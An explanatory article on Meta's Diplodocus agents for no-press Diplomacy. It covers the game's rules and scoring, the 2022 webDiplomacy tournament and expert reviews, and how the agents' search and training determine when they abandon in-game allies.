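# Trust and predictability in AI negotiation partners: can an agent be exploited because its alliance switching is predictable?

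## What makes Diplomacy a test of whom to trust?

Diplomacy is a strategy board game in which seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe in the years before the First World War. Nothing depends on chance after the players draw their countries. Only one player can win outright, but nobody starts out strong enough to get far alone. This makes the game a mixed-motive setting, in which the parties gain by cooperating but also compete with one another, as in a wage negotiation.

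AI researchers took up Diplomacy because self-play, the method behind the great successes in chess and Go, falls short in it. By playing against itself, a program can learn to play a two-player contest in a way that will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) points out that this guarantee disappears once a program has to cooperate with people. Humans use only a few of the countless possible conventions for working together, and a program that has only played itself may settle on different ones. The paper's agent, Diplodocus, learned partly from records of human games. Like any player, it has to find allies and at some point leave them, and a partner who can foresee when it will leave may be able to profit.

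### Centres, orders and support

The map has 34 supply centres. Each power starts with three, except Russia, which starts with four, and the other twelve start unowned. Each centre supports one army or fleet, so a player who gains centres gains forces. A player who reaches 18 centres wins the game, which is called a solo. Otherwise, the game can end when the surviving players agree to a draw or when it reaches a time limit.

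Every game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. In each turn, the players talk, secretly write an order for each of their units, and then reveal their orders at the same time. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), centres change hands only after the Fall turn, when a centre goes to the player whose unit is on it. A player whose unit leaves a centre still owns it unless another player's unit is there when Fall ends.

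All units in Diplomacy have the same strength and only one can occupy a province, so a lone army cannot push another out. A second unit has to give up its own move to support the attack, which then has the strength of two units. The supporting unit can belong to another player, and the attacker cannot refuse the support.

No agreement binds anyone. Players may promise support in writing and then order something else, and the rules provide no penalty.

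### One border, two turns

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example of support between allies that is worth extending. England has an army in Belgium, a supply centre. France has an army in Burgundy, and Germany has one in the Ruhr. All three provinces border one another. We assume no other units are nearby.

In Spring, England attacks the German army in the Ruhr. The attack would fail without support, because it would be one army against one. France supports it from Burgundy, so England wins two to one and takes the Ruhr. The German army retreats to Munich, a German home centre that borders both the Ruhr and Burgundy. Belgium is now empty, and the French army in Burgundy is next to it.

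England could have kept a second unit in Belgium as a guard, but then that unit would not be fighting Germany. An alliance is useful largely because each ally can move troops away from their shared border and use them elsewhere. But having fewer troops there also makes it easier for one ally to attack the other by surprise, which Diplomacy players call a stab.

Come Fall, France can support England again, this time from the Ruhr into Munich, or it can walk into Belgium. England can press on to Munich or turn back to protect Belgium. Both write their orders without seeing the other's. If the German army simply defends, the year ends with these changes in supply centres:

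| | England attacks Munich | England turns back to Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| France supports the attack on Munich | England +1, France 0 | no change |
| France moves into Belgium | England −1, France +1 | no change (the two armies block each other) |

If only this turn counts, France never does worse by stabbing and sometimes does better. But France had to support England's attack first. If it had moved to Belgium in Spring instead, the attack would have failed, and the English army would have stayed in Belgium and blocked the French move.

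If anything holds France back, it is that France may want English help next year and five other players are watching. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* warn new players that someone who lies all the time will run out of willing allies. Game records partly show how far this restrains people. Niculae and colleagues studied 249 games from two online platforms, treating a run of mutual support as a friendship. A friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. Long partnerships were safer, but a player who left a border open to an old ally was still taking a considerable risk.

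### With messages and without

In full-press Diplomacy, players exchange private messages before each turn. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes an English player who offers to support a German fleet into Sweden. Germany can accept and then send the fleet against English-held Norway instead, so what it promised can be compared with what it did.

In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, players cannot send messages. Diplodocus plays this version. Players can still signal, but only through their orders. For example, using an army to support a neighbour's unit, even when the neighbour did not need it, suggests an offer of friendship. Players make no explicit promises that they could break, so a stab means turning on someone with whom they had built up cooperation over earlier moves.

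In no-press Diplomacy, where players cannot exchange messages, a player must be somewhat predictable to have allies at all. A support order for an attack counts only if it names the exact move the other unit makes. If France supports an English attack from Belgium into the Ruhr and the English army goes to Holland instead, the support is wasted. France has to guess the move because the two cannot agree on it beforehand. A player whom others cannot read will therefore get little useful help with its attacks.

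### What a draw is worth

The temptation to stab also depends on how the players score a game that nobody wins. Bakhtin and colleagues describe two common systems. Draw-size scoring divides the win equally among the survivors. Sum-of-squares scoring, which they use for most of their work, gives each player the square of his own number of centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares:

score of player i = Cᵢ² ÷ (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

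Suppose four players survive with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres. The squares are 144, 100, 64 and 16, which add up to 324, so the leader scores 144 ÷ 324, or 44.4%, and the others score 30.9%, 19.8% and 4.9%.

If the leader now takes one centre from its ally in second place, the counts become 13, 9, 8 and 4, and the squares add up to 330. The leader's score rises to 51.2% and the ally's drops to 24.5%. Under draw-size scoring, the same attack would have gained the leader nothing, since the same four players survive and each still gets a quarter. Squaring the counts makes single centres valuable, above all to a player who already has many. The leader would have done almost as well by taking a centre from the player with 8, which would have brought its score to 50.6%. An agent that maximises this score has no reason to spare an ally except for what the ally will do afterwards.

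### Policies and what others can do with them

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. The rule may be random, for instance "support France two times in three, otherwise hold". An action in Diplomacy is a full set of orders, one per unit. Bakhtin and colleagues put the average at 26 valid orders per unit, so a player with three units has more than 17,000 combinations to choose from.

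A best response is the policy that earns the most against given policies of the other players. BRBot, one of the agents that Bakhtin and colleagues tested, approximates a best response to a program that imitates human play, so it is not guaranteed to do well against other opponents.

An agent is predictable if others can forecast its next action, or the condition that triggers it, better than chance. The condition matters more here because, with thousands of possible actions, others will rarely guess an agent's exact orders. But they may well notice that it drops an ally whenever the ally's border is undefended. An agent's switching trigger is the condition under which it leaves one alliance for another.

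An agent is exploitable if someone who knows its policy can use that knowledge to gain at the agent's expense. For example, a French player might always support England until Belgium is empty and then always try to seize it. An English player who knows this accepts the help in Spring, turns back in Fall, and keeps both the Ruhr and Belgium, so France spends a year helping a rival and gains nothing.

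A predictable agent is not necessarily exploitable, because whether a forecast hurts it depends on what the other player can do with that forecast. If France supports England as long as England returns the favour and attacks once the favours stop, England can easily predict what France will do, but this knowledge mostly gives England a reason to keep helping. A player who picked legal orders by rolling dice would be very easy to beat, even though its orders would be very hard to predict. Some randomness can help, though. Bakhtin and colleagues note that, because all orders are simultaneous, the best policy may have to be partly random so that opponents cannot anticipate it.

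### Predicting, relying, trusting

Renegade Game Studios says that knowing whom to trust, and when, is the heart of the game. "I trust him" can mean that I know what he will do, that I am counting on it, or that I have made myself vulnerable to him. The Belgian border example separates these three meanings. England predicts France when it forecasts France's Fall order, relies on France when it builds the attack on Munich around that forecast, and trusts France when it leaves Belgium empty. Germany can also predict that France will support the attack, but it has no reason to trust France.

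Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction between kinds of trust. *Trust in Close Relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) surveyed established couples and divided trust into three components. Predictability is how consistent a partner's specific behaviour has been. Dependability concerns the partner's character, the qualities that justify confidence when one could get hurt; one questionnaire item asks whether the partner can be relied on to keep promises. Faith is confidence that the partner will go on caring in circumstances that past behaviour does not cover. In their model, the components develop as the relationship does.

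The survey is weak evidence. Forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls it seriously under-powered and its results preliminary. The distinction is still useful because it separates a record of conduct from a judgement about the reasons for it. A long run of French support orders is a record of conduct, but it does not show whether France supports England out of settled policy or because no centre has yet been worth taking.

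The philosopher Annette Baier went further and argued that counting on someone's habits is not trust. In *Trust and Antitrust*, she gives the example of Immanuel Kant, who kept such regular hours that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trust, in her sense, is reliance on another's good will. Someone who trusts accepts that the other could do harm but does not expect it, which is why only trust can be betrayed.

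The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* includes the objection to her account that we trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well. It also describes a rival view from Russell Hardin, who holds that a trustworthy person looks after my interests because he wants our relationship to continue. Hardin's view fits Diplomacy fairly well, since an ally keeps to the alliance for as long as it is worth having. The usual objection to his view is that it describes only reliability. That objection is somewhat weaker in Diplomacy, because everyone knows that an ally who wants a solo victory must eventually break the alliance.

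It is doubtful that a game-playing program has good will, so a narrower definition of trust keeps only the part of Baier's account that can be observed on the map. Trust is then the willingness to leave oneself open to a partner in the expectation that the partner will not take advantage. England can trust a program in this sense by leaving Belgium empty, regardless of what goes on inside the program. A good forecast can replace most of this trust, because if England knows on which turn its ally will switch, it can leave Belgium open until then and defend it just in time.

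One of the experts who reviewed games by Diplodocus-Low, a version of Meta's agent, seems to have had something like this in mind. The expert chose it as an ally partly because it was "quite predictable in what motivates it to change alliances", and called this "potentially exploitable". Predicting when the agent will switch is different from profiting from it. Could a partner who had learned what triggers a switch use that knowledge to take centres from the agent, or would the partner only have found an ally that was easier to work with?

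## What did expert players say about Diplodocus, and how much does it show?

The remark about exploiting Diplodocus-Low comes from a review that Meta's researchers requested after a tournament that measured how well their agents scored against human players. The review covered what the agents were like to play with, which the tournament could not show because nobody in a game knew which player was the bot.

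### Two hundred games

The games ran on the Diplomacy website webDiplomacy from late December 2021 to April 2022. The organisers offered roughly $15 an hour in the site's forum thread announcing the tournament, *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open*. They mainly wanted people with no-press experience, but anyone could apply. Bakhtin and colleagues report that 62 people took part in 200 games, each with one bot and six humans. Four agents played 50 games each.

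Players had five minutes per turn and did not know when the game would end. From 1909 on, each game year began with a 20% chance of ending the game, rising to 40% in 1913. This matters for stabs because a player who knows that a turn is the last has nothing to lose by attacking an ally, whereas here the ally might still be useful the next year. The contractor that ran the games ended many of the first 80 or so too early.

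The table gives the results against humans and the results of a separate test in which the agents played only against other programs. The margins are one standard error. An average player scores one seventh, or 14.3%.

| Agent | What it is | Score against humans | Elo rating | Elo rank | Score against bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | trained by self-play, but held close to human play | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 | 28% ± 1% |
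| Diplodocus-Low | the same, but freer to depart from human play | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 | 29% ± 1% |
| BRBot | approximate best response to a program that imitates humans | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 | 18% ± 1% |
| DORA | trained by self-play from scratch, without human games | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 | 13% ± 1% |

The ranks cover the 43 participants, humans and agents, who played at least five games. Elo ratings adjust for the strength of a player's opponents and, in this version, for the country the player drew. A 400-point lead corresponds to a tenfold difference in expected score, so the 29-point gap between the two Diplodocus agents corresponds to a difference of about 18%. Drawing France rather than England made a much larger difference, 102 points.

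The scores show that both Diplodocus agents are strong players, but they give little evidence of which is stronger. Diplodocus-Low beat BRBot by three percentage points, with a standard error of almost six. Its lead over DORA is much more certain, at 13 points with a standard error of five. Bakhtin and colleagues write that the human tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, and does not by itself clearly separate it from BRBot. The games between bots do separate the two, by about ten points.

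Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, but one played two games and the other played one. Among people who played at least five games, the best averaged 25% over 13 games.

### What anonymity hid

The players knew that each game had a bot. The site hid everyone's identity until the game ended, and the rules forbade players from talking to each other on or off the site.

Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to stop the humans from ganging up on the bot. At the start of a no-press game, a player has little reason to attack one neighbour rather than another, and the six humans cannot discuss whom to attack. If they could all see which player was the bot, attacking it first would be an obvious plan, and the bot would do badly however well it played. The organisers also paid people by the hour, with a small bonus for finishing a game, so that nobody could earn more by secretly working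 with a friend.

People who play Diplomacy regularly learn each other's styles and use this knowledge to decide whom to trust. They couldn't do this here because the players were anonymous. England may have learned from earlier games that a certain player always grabs an undefended centre, but this only helps if England knows that this player is now France.

However, anonymity lasted only until a game ended. The webDiplomacy tournament page lists finished games with dates and usernames, and participants followed the bot's results closely. One participant kept a spreadsheet of everybody's scores on the webDiplomacy forum. At the end of January 2022, the bot's average was 26.63% and his own was 26.65%. A few days later he added a breakdown by country, which showed the bot well ahead of the average human with every country except Austria, where it was significantly worse. Another player had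 looked through two or three of the bot's games as Italy and was disappointed by them.

So a keen player could study the bot between games. In the next game, they would have had only five minutes and the other players' orders to work out which of six strangers was the bot. People may have made good guesses, but the tournament results do not include any.

The bot they were studying also changed. The keeper of the spreadsheet noticed its style shift "dramatically around game 50", which would fit a switch from one Diplodocus agent to the other, since each played 50 games. In the second round, players on the webDiplomacy forum found the bot much weaker. An organiser explained after the tournament that two "baseline" bots had replaced the main one for comparison. By March, someone who had learned the January bot's habits would have been facing a different program. The most active human in the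 published ranking played 57 games, an average of about 14 per agent, and could not tell which agent they were facing in any of them until afterwards.

Diplodocus-Low's 26% score is poor evidence that it is hard to exploit, because its opponents had few chances to use anything they had learned about it. The score does show that it did well among strangers who did not know what it was, which is different from playing with a regular partner.

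### Three experts, 84 games

Bakhtin and colleagues asked for the expert review to examine the part of Diplomacy that anonymity had removed. They gave each of three unnamed experts 28 games, seven from each of the four agents, with one game for each country. No two experts read the same game, so the review covered 84 games. The researchers removed usernames and dates and called the agents Agent1 to Agent4, so an expert could tell which games belonged to the same agent, but not which agent it was.

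The experts first commented on each agent separately and then compared them.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest agent | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Most human-like | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Would most like to cooperate with | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Strength of Diplodocus-Low | exceptional | very weak | very strong |
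| Its ability to cooperate | pretty good | poor | good |
| Strength of Diplodocus-High | practical but boring, with some poor tactics | strong | generally strong |
| Its ability to cooperate | low | very strong in one game, self-defeating in others | good |

All three experts named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with. These votes are weaker evidence than they seem, and less useful than the experts' comments. Two of the four agents were versions of Diplodocus, so three people choosing at random would all pick a Diplodocus agent one time in eight.

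None of the experts rated DORA highly. Expert 2 wrote that it picked fights in places where it had no reason to be, and Expert 3 wrote that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Expert 1 described a game in which DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack. DORA did not appear to consider that people might hold grudges.

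Expert 1 found BRBot hyperactive, saying that it sent friendly signals to every other country, which made the signals uninformative, and still stabbed when it had an opening. Expert 2 saw support orders with no strategy behind them. According to Expert 3, BRBot almost always gave the upper hand to any player it tried to work with, and it issued some support orders as if losing its own centres to that player did not matter.

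If Expert 3 is right, BRBot was the easiest of the four to exploit as an ally. Yet it averaged 23% and finished ahead of 36 of the 39 ranked humans, possibly because its opponents did not know who they were playing against. A weakness that an expert can see in seven labelled games may do an agent very little harm when opponents cannot connect the agent with its earlier play.

### "Potentially exploitable"

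Expert 1 chose Diplodocus-Low when asked which agent they would like to cooperate with, because they like how it plays and think the two of them would "vibe". The expert also thinks a partner might be able to exploit the agent's predictable motives for changing sides, despite its strong tactics.

So the expert gives exploitability as a reason to want the agent as an ally. This makes sense because an ally in Diplomacy is also a rival, and part of what makes a good ally is that you expect to outlast it. Similarly, the expert would "love to be on a board with DORA" because this would greatly improve the expert's chances of a solo win. The expert ranks Diplodocus-High last because it seems to be "in it for itself" and hard to work with.

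Elsewhere in the review, Expert 1 calls Diplodocus-Low a favourite "by some distance" for cooperation, but says it seems to reassess its alliances every turn, so it sometimes undoes its good work in signalling and supporting before it can collect the gains. The expert cites its games as Russia and Italy as examples.

The two remarks are compatible, because an agent that may drop an ally on any turn can still be predictable if its reasons stay the same while the position changes. In the Belgian border example, France might check every Fall whether Belgium is empty, and take it if it is. England can then predict what France will do, even though France reconsiders the alliance every turn. But England can't count on French help three turns ahead unless it can also foresee the position three turns ahead.

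The weakness hurts Diplodocus-Low even when no one exploits it. If it supports a neighbour for two turns and switches just before the neighbour would have returned the favour, that support is wasted. A partner who saw the switch coming could take the support and plan for the switch, but Expert 1 does not describe a case of this.

Expert 3 noticed a different kind of predictability in Diplodocus-High. It picks a favourite ally and, if that player declines, often keeps proposing the alliance instead of looking for another. It also frequently tries to ally with a player who is attacking it. Expert 3 does not call this behaviour exploitable, but it looks easier to exploit than anything Expert 1 describes in Diplodocus-Low, because the favourite can take centres from Diplodocus-High and still receive alliance offers.

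Expert 3 objected that other players could do so little about Diplodocus-High. A neighbour under attack from it would be frustrated, because the agent ignores who is willing to work with it. This may explain why Experts 1 and 3 both preferred Diplodocus-Low as a partner. If you know what makes an agent change sides, you can give it a reason to join you or to stay. You could also use that knowledge to cheat the agent, but its main everyday use may be to make cooperation possible.

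Expert 2 also saw steadiness in Diplodocus-High and admired it. In that expert's games, the agent let weak allies survive even though its units were next to them and could easily have taken their centres. An ally can safely leave its border with such a player undefended.

### Why the experts disagreed

Expert 2's opinion of Diplodocus-Low is nearly the reverse of the other two. Expert 2 said it abandoned its position for "questionable adventures" that mostly failed. In one game as England, it was in Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh, an English home centre. It kept its remaining home centres only because France and Germany were under attack from the south. It didn't give support orders when they would have helped, and many of those it gave were meaningless. Expert 3, by contrast, thought it signalled alliances very clearly, as a human would.

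"Very weak" is hard to reconcile with an average of 26% over 50 games, but it may fairly describe the seven games that Expert 2 read. A standard error of four points over 50 games implies that single games vary by about 28 points around the average. The standard error for seven games is then about 11 points, so Diplodocus-Low could easily have averaged 15% in one expert's games and 37% in another's. Expert 1 mentions the agent's "great results", so the outcomes probably influenced the verdicts.

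The experts' judgments also depend on taste. Expert 1 also thought Diplodocus-Low was too aggressive at times, particularly in a game as Austria, but considered its risks generally correct. Expert 2 might have considered the play in that same game reckless. Because each expert reviewed different games, the review covered 21 of each agent's 50 games instead of seven. But this also makes it impossible to tell how much the experts disagreed about the agent and how much their views differed because they had seen different games.

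Only Expert 1 made the remark about predictability. Expert 3 liked Diplodocus-Low just as much but said nothing about foreseeing its switches. Expert 2 complained of random-looking behaviour, the opposite of what one would expect from an agent whose motives are easy to read.

### What a test would need

Expert 1 was reading finished games and knew which country the agent was playing, which makes it easy to overrate how predictable the agent was. Once an agent has left an ally, something in the position usually seems to explain it, such as an open border or an ally who has grown too large. But the same thing may have been there on many other turns when the agent stayed. To show that Diplodocus-Low is predictable, the expert would have had to write down a forecast before looking at each new set of orders, and then do better than someone who always guessed that the alliance would continue. Bakhtin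 and colleagues asked only for a general opinion of the agents.

Showing that a predictable agent is also exploitable would need a second test, in which someone plays against the agent, knows which country it has, and tries to profit from its habits. Meta's researchers report no such test for Diplodocus-Low. One would be practical, since they had already run a similar one on an earlier agent, SearchBot. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that a human expert could not exploit SearchBot even by playing it repeatedly.

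That result does not carry over to Diplodocus-Low, which the researchers trained differently. Diplodocus-Low's higher score in the games between bots (29%, compared with 7% for SearchBot) does not show that it is harder to exploit, because those opponents were not looking for its weaknesses either. An agent can do very well against players who don't know its habits and still lose to one who has worked them out.

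Expert 1 also doesn't say what motivates Diplodocus-Low to change alliances, so nobody can check the claim against the agent's games. The closest hint comes when the expert discusses the agent's strength and says it seems to understand the strategic value of a position and to act efficiently on it. If the agent uses the same judgement to choose allies, a strong player who values positions similarly would often predict a switch. Whether it does use that judgement depends on how it chooses its orders.

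## Why does Diplodocus change sides when it does?

Every turn, Diplodocus searches for the orders that should score highest given what the other six players are likely to do. It scores supporting a neighbour the same way as attacking one, and has no separate step for choosing allies. An apparent alliance is a run of turns on which helping the same neighbour scored best. It ends on the first turn when something else scores better, even by a very small margin.

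### One turn, from the map to the orders

The agent uses two neural networks. A policy network estimates how likely each player is to choose each set of orders. A value network estimates what share of the final score each player will get from a given position, with the seven shares adding up to 100%.

Suppose Diplodocus is playing France in the Belgian border example and has to write its Fall orders. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the turn goes like this:

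1. The policy network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. The agent ignores all other orders.
2. For any combination of the seven players' orders, the rules determine the next position, and the value network scores it. The agent looks only one turn ahead, so later events count only through this score.
3. The program runs a search in many rounds (256 per turn during training). In each round it draws one set of orders per player, favouring those that have done well so far. It then works out what each candidate would have earned against the orders drawn for the other players, and updates its averages.
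4. The agent draws its real orders from the probabilities that the search has reached.

The rounds should bring the players close to an equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing only their own policy. As with self-play, the proof covers only two-player contests, but the method also performs well in seven-player Diplomacy.

On the next turn, the agent starts again from the new position. Expert 1's comment that Diplodocus-Low seems to reassess its alliances every turn was therefore literally true, and it is also true of Diplodocus-High.

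The first step also limits what the agent can do to an ally, because it will not make a stab that the policy network does not propose, however profitable the stab would be. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a position in which France is doing well unless Austria finds one of exactly two sets of orders. Random sampling has about a one in a million chance of finding either. A trained network does far better, but it can still miss good orders. Gray and colleagues found endgames in which none of SearchBot's candidate orders could have prevented a loss.

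### The pull towards human play

The search has to turn average values into probabilities. It builds on an older algorithm called hedge, which makes an action exponentially more likely the better it has done on average. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a penalty for departing from human play and named the result piKL. Each player in the search now maximises

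value − λ × (distance from human play)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With this penalty, the probability of choosing action a becomes

π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ) )

Here Q(a) is the average value of action a over the rounds so far, against the orders drawn for the other players. τ(a) is the probability that a program trained to imitate humans would choose a, and λ is the strength of the pull towards that imitator. Diplodocus's imitator learned from about 46,000 games on webDiplomacy, using only moves by the better-rated half of players.

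κ is a temperature, which keeps the search from settling on one action too early. It equals 3S ÷ (10√t), where t is the number of rounds so far and S is the standard deviation of the player's results in them, so it shrinks as the search goes on.

With a very large λ, the values hardly matter and the player copies humans. With λ and κ both near zero, it picks the action with the highest value.

A little of this pull makes an agent stronger. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, search with λ = 0.001 scored about 5% better than search with no pull and predicted human moves better. With λ = 0.1, search predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much.

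piKL gives a player one fixed λ. Diplodocus uses a variant called DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"), which draws a new λ for each player in every round, with equal chances of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. One can think of these as four types of player, from a nearly pure maximiser to someone who mostly follows custom. The search allows for the possibility that any player is any of these types, but the agent always plays as the λ = 0.0001 type itself. The exception is the first turn, when it uses λ = 0.01 so that its openings are more varied and look more human.

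### How small an advantage is enough

Suppose that humans in France's place would support their ally 90% of the time and attack it 10% of the time. The search finds that attacking is worth one percentage point more of the final score. If κ is close to zero, the formula simplifies, and the odds of supporting rather than attacking are

9 × exp(−0.01 ÷ λ)

The 9 comes from human custom (90% divided by 10%), and the exponential comes from the temptation. The agent would attack half the time if the temptation were λ × log 9, which is the value in the last column of the table.

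| λ | Chance of supporting the ally when attacking is worth 1 point more | Advantage at which it attacks half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 22 points |
| 0.01 | 77% | 2.2 points |
| 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.22 points |
| 0.0001 | practically zero | 0.022 points |

At λ = 0.0001, the setting Diplodocus plays at, human loyalty to allies counts for only about 0.02 percentage points of score. By comparison, the leader in the earlier scoring example gained almost seven points by taking one centre from its ally. Human custom therefore matters little except when options score almost equally. Even if humans attacked in this position only once in a million times, an advantage of 0.14 points would make the agent attack half the time, provided the attack was among its 30 candidates.

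In practice κ is not quite zero, which makes the agent's choice less certain when two options have nearly the same value. If a player's results vary by about five points between rounds, κ is about 0.0009 after 256 rounds, nine times the agent's λ. If attacking is worth one point more than supporting its ally, the agent still attacks more than 99.9% of the time. But if attacking is worth only a tenth of a point more, it supports its ally about a third of the time.

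Someone forecasting a player with λ = 0.1 can mostly rely on custom and will be right 89% of the time in this example. Custom doesn't help with Diplodocus, but anyone who can estimate the values can predict almost exactly what it will do. The hardest player to forecast is in between, at a λ of about 0.0046, where custom and temptation cancel out and even someone who knows all the numbers will be right only half the time.

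A human partner cannot see the agent's estimates and has to judge the values from the board. If that judgement is typically off by five points, the partner will not notice a one-point advantage, and the switch will seem to have no cause. An undefended centre worth seven points is much easier to spot. If Expert 1 really could foresee Diplodocus-Low's changes of alliance, the agent was probably switching for large, obvious gains like this one. This is an inference from the design, since the expert saw the agent's orders but not its estimates.

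### What the ally will do in reply

The example treated the one-point advantage as given, but it depends on what the ally does, and the ally's best orders depend in turn on what it expects from France. Suppose the value network scores the Fall turn on the Belgian border as follows, in percentage points relative to a quiet turn:

| | England attacks Munich | England turns back to Belgium |
|---|---|---|
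| France supports the attack on Munich | France 0, England +2 | France 0, England 0 |
| France moves into Belgium | France +3, England −3 | France −1, England 0 |

These numbers are invented. The −1 stands for the damage to France's relations with England when a stab fails. If France were sure to stab, England would turn back. But if England were sure to turn back, France would do better to support, and then England would want to attack Munich. In the only equilibrium, France supports 60% of the time and England attacks Munich 25% of the time. Even someone who knew every value in the table could then predict only the probability of each move.

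Searches of this kind mix actions much more in some positions than in others. In one run that Gray and colleagues published for the first turn of the game, SearchBot's search gave France a 92% chance of playing one particular set of orders, while Italy's most likely set had only a 42% chance. Opponents also can't fully predict SearchBot from its code, because its final policy often settles on very few actions, and which ones depends on random numbers drawn during the search that opponents cannot see.

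The four types make Diplodocus less random than its equilibrium. The 60% in the border example is an average over the types that France might be. If humans would support 90% of the time, the two most human-like types support about that often, because a small difference in value barely changes their choices. The other two types must then attack much more often to bring the average down to 60%. Diplodocus plays the λ = 0.0001 type, which by the formula attacks almost every time, even though the search puts the average probability of support at 60%.

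This gap is deliberate. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the other players do not know the agent's true type, so the search should not let them respond as if they did. In the earlier one-point example, the four types would support the ally 41% of the time on average. The search works out the ally's orders against that average, and the agent then attacks. It chooses its orders assuming that its partners expect someone more loyal than it is, which is reasonable if they are anonymous strangers but not if they have studied the agent.

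### Same λ, different loyalty

The three experts found that the two Diplodocus agents treated their allies differently. Expert 2 praised Diplodocus-High for sparing weak allies, and Expert 1 complained that Diplodocus-Low undid its own good work. "High" and "Low" refer to how strongly each agent was pulled towards human play during training. In games, both agents use the same search and play at λ = 0.0001 after the first turn, so any difference in loyalty must come from their networks.

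Bakhtin and colleagues trained these networks with RL-DiL-piKL. The networks start by imitating human players. The program then plays huge numbers of games against itself, using the DiL-piKL search to choose every player's orders. After each turn, it moves the value network's estimate for the old position closer to the average value of the positions that the search predicted would follow. It also trains the policy network to propose the orders that the search favoured. As the networks improve, the search chooses better orders, which improves the games used for further training.

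Diplodocus-High trained with players whose λ was 0.01 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with players whose λ was 0.0001 or 0.1. In the one-point example, players with a λ of 0.01 or 0.1 usually stay with their ally (77% and 89% of the time, respectively). Players with a λ of 0.0001, which only Diplodocus-Low trained with, almost never do.

This suggests an explanation for what the experts saw that doesn't require either agent to have a built-in tendency toward disloyalty. Diplodocus-High's value network learned from games in which players mostly kept their alliances when betrayal offered only a small gain, so it may value having an ally more highly and less often favour attacking one. Diplodocus-Low's network learned from games in which half of the draws produced a player who would abandon an ally for almost no gain. In those games, an alliance is worth less and a centre already held is worth more.

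This explanation is a guess, and it does not fit Expert 1's view that Diplodocus-High was the selfish one. Each expert read only seven games per agent, so the difference in loyalty may be partly due to chance. A fairly direct test would be to run both value networks on the same positions and compare the value each assigns to an ally's empty border.

There is better evidence that training matters more than the search used in play. DiL-piKL scored hardly better than plain hedge when Bakhtin and colleagues ran it on networks that had only imitated humans. The same search brought a large improvement when they ran it on networks trained with RL-DiL-piKL.

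The other two agents in the tournament are useful comparisons because their training took the same ideas to extremes. BRBot trained as a single player with λ = 0 among players whose λ was practically infinite. Those players acted like the human imitator whatever BRBot did, so BRBot learned the best response to them. The paper's list of settings swaps the two λ values, but its text and the agent's name make the correct order clear.

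This method is risky because a best response can do very badly against players it wasn't trained to beat, as *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) points out. In Gray and colleagues' tests, an earlier bot also called BRBot averaged 69% against six copies of the imitator it had been built to beat, but 11% against six copies of SearchBot. The imitator also blunders more than good human players do, so in training, the later BRBot's neighbours might often have failed to take centres it left at risk. This may be why Expert 3 saw it issue support orders that exposed its own centres. Diplodocus's training includes players who notice such chances.

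DORA, by contrast, learned only from games against itself. In the 2021 study that introduced it, Bakhtin and colleagues found that a single agent trained on human data did extremely badly among six DORAs, and that a single DORA did poorly among six of those agents. The two populations seem to have settled on different conventions, so an agent from one misreads the players in the other. Jacob and colleagues compared DORA with human players more directly and found that its preferred order for a unit matched the human's only 29.1% of the time.

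A human ally and DORA would therefore struggle to predict each other. Expert 1 describes DORA playing Turkey and repeatedly expecting Russia not to attack. This looks like an example, because another DORA playing Russia might well have left Turkey alone.

### One turn of memory

People often stay with an ally because of what the two have been through together, but Bakhtin and colleagues describe no input to Diplodocus's networks that is older than the previous movement turn. The networks receive the current position, the position at that previous turn, and the orders players have given since then. They also receive the season, the year, the scoring system and the number of new units each player may build.

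DipNet, a 2019 Diplomacy agent that imitated human players, used something closer to a record of friendships. Anthony and colleagues, who call these inputs "alliance features", replaced them with the previous position and the recent orders, and later agents kept the change. It was one of several improvements that together made the network better at predicting human moves.

Unless the program stores something that the paper does not mention, Diplodocus cannot commit to an ally or retaliate for an old betrayal. Suppose England stabbed France in 1903 and both have since returned to their old borders. In 1906, Diplodocus as France will treat England exactly as it would treat a neighbour who had always been loyal, as long as the position and the latest orders are the same. Old conflicts usually leave traces on the board, though, such as a lost centre or armies massed on a border, and the networks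 can respond to those.

Human players have longer memories than the agent, which could lead it to underestimate how much a stab will hurt it. Gray and colleagues noticed that SearchBot sometimes kept attacking players whose help it needed to stop someone else from winning. One possible reason they suggest is that its network's input included only the board and the latest moves, so it could not predict how people would react to being attacked.

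Diplodocus has the same short memory, and so did every other player in its training games, so no opponent could hold a grudge over anything not visible on the board. The value network first learned from human games, in which people take revenge, but it saw only one turn of history at a time, and self-play then revised what it had learned.

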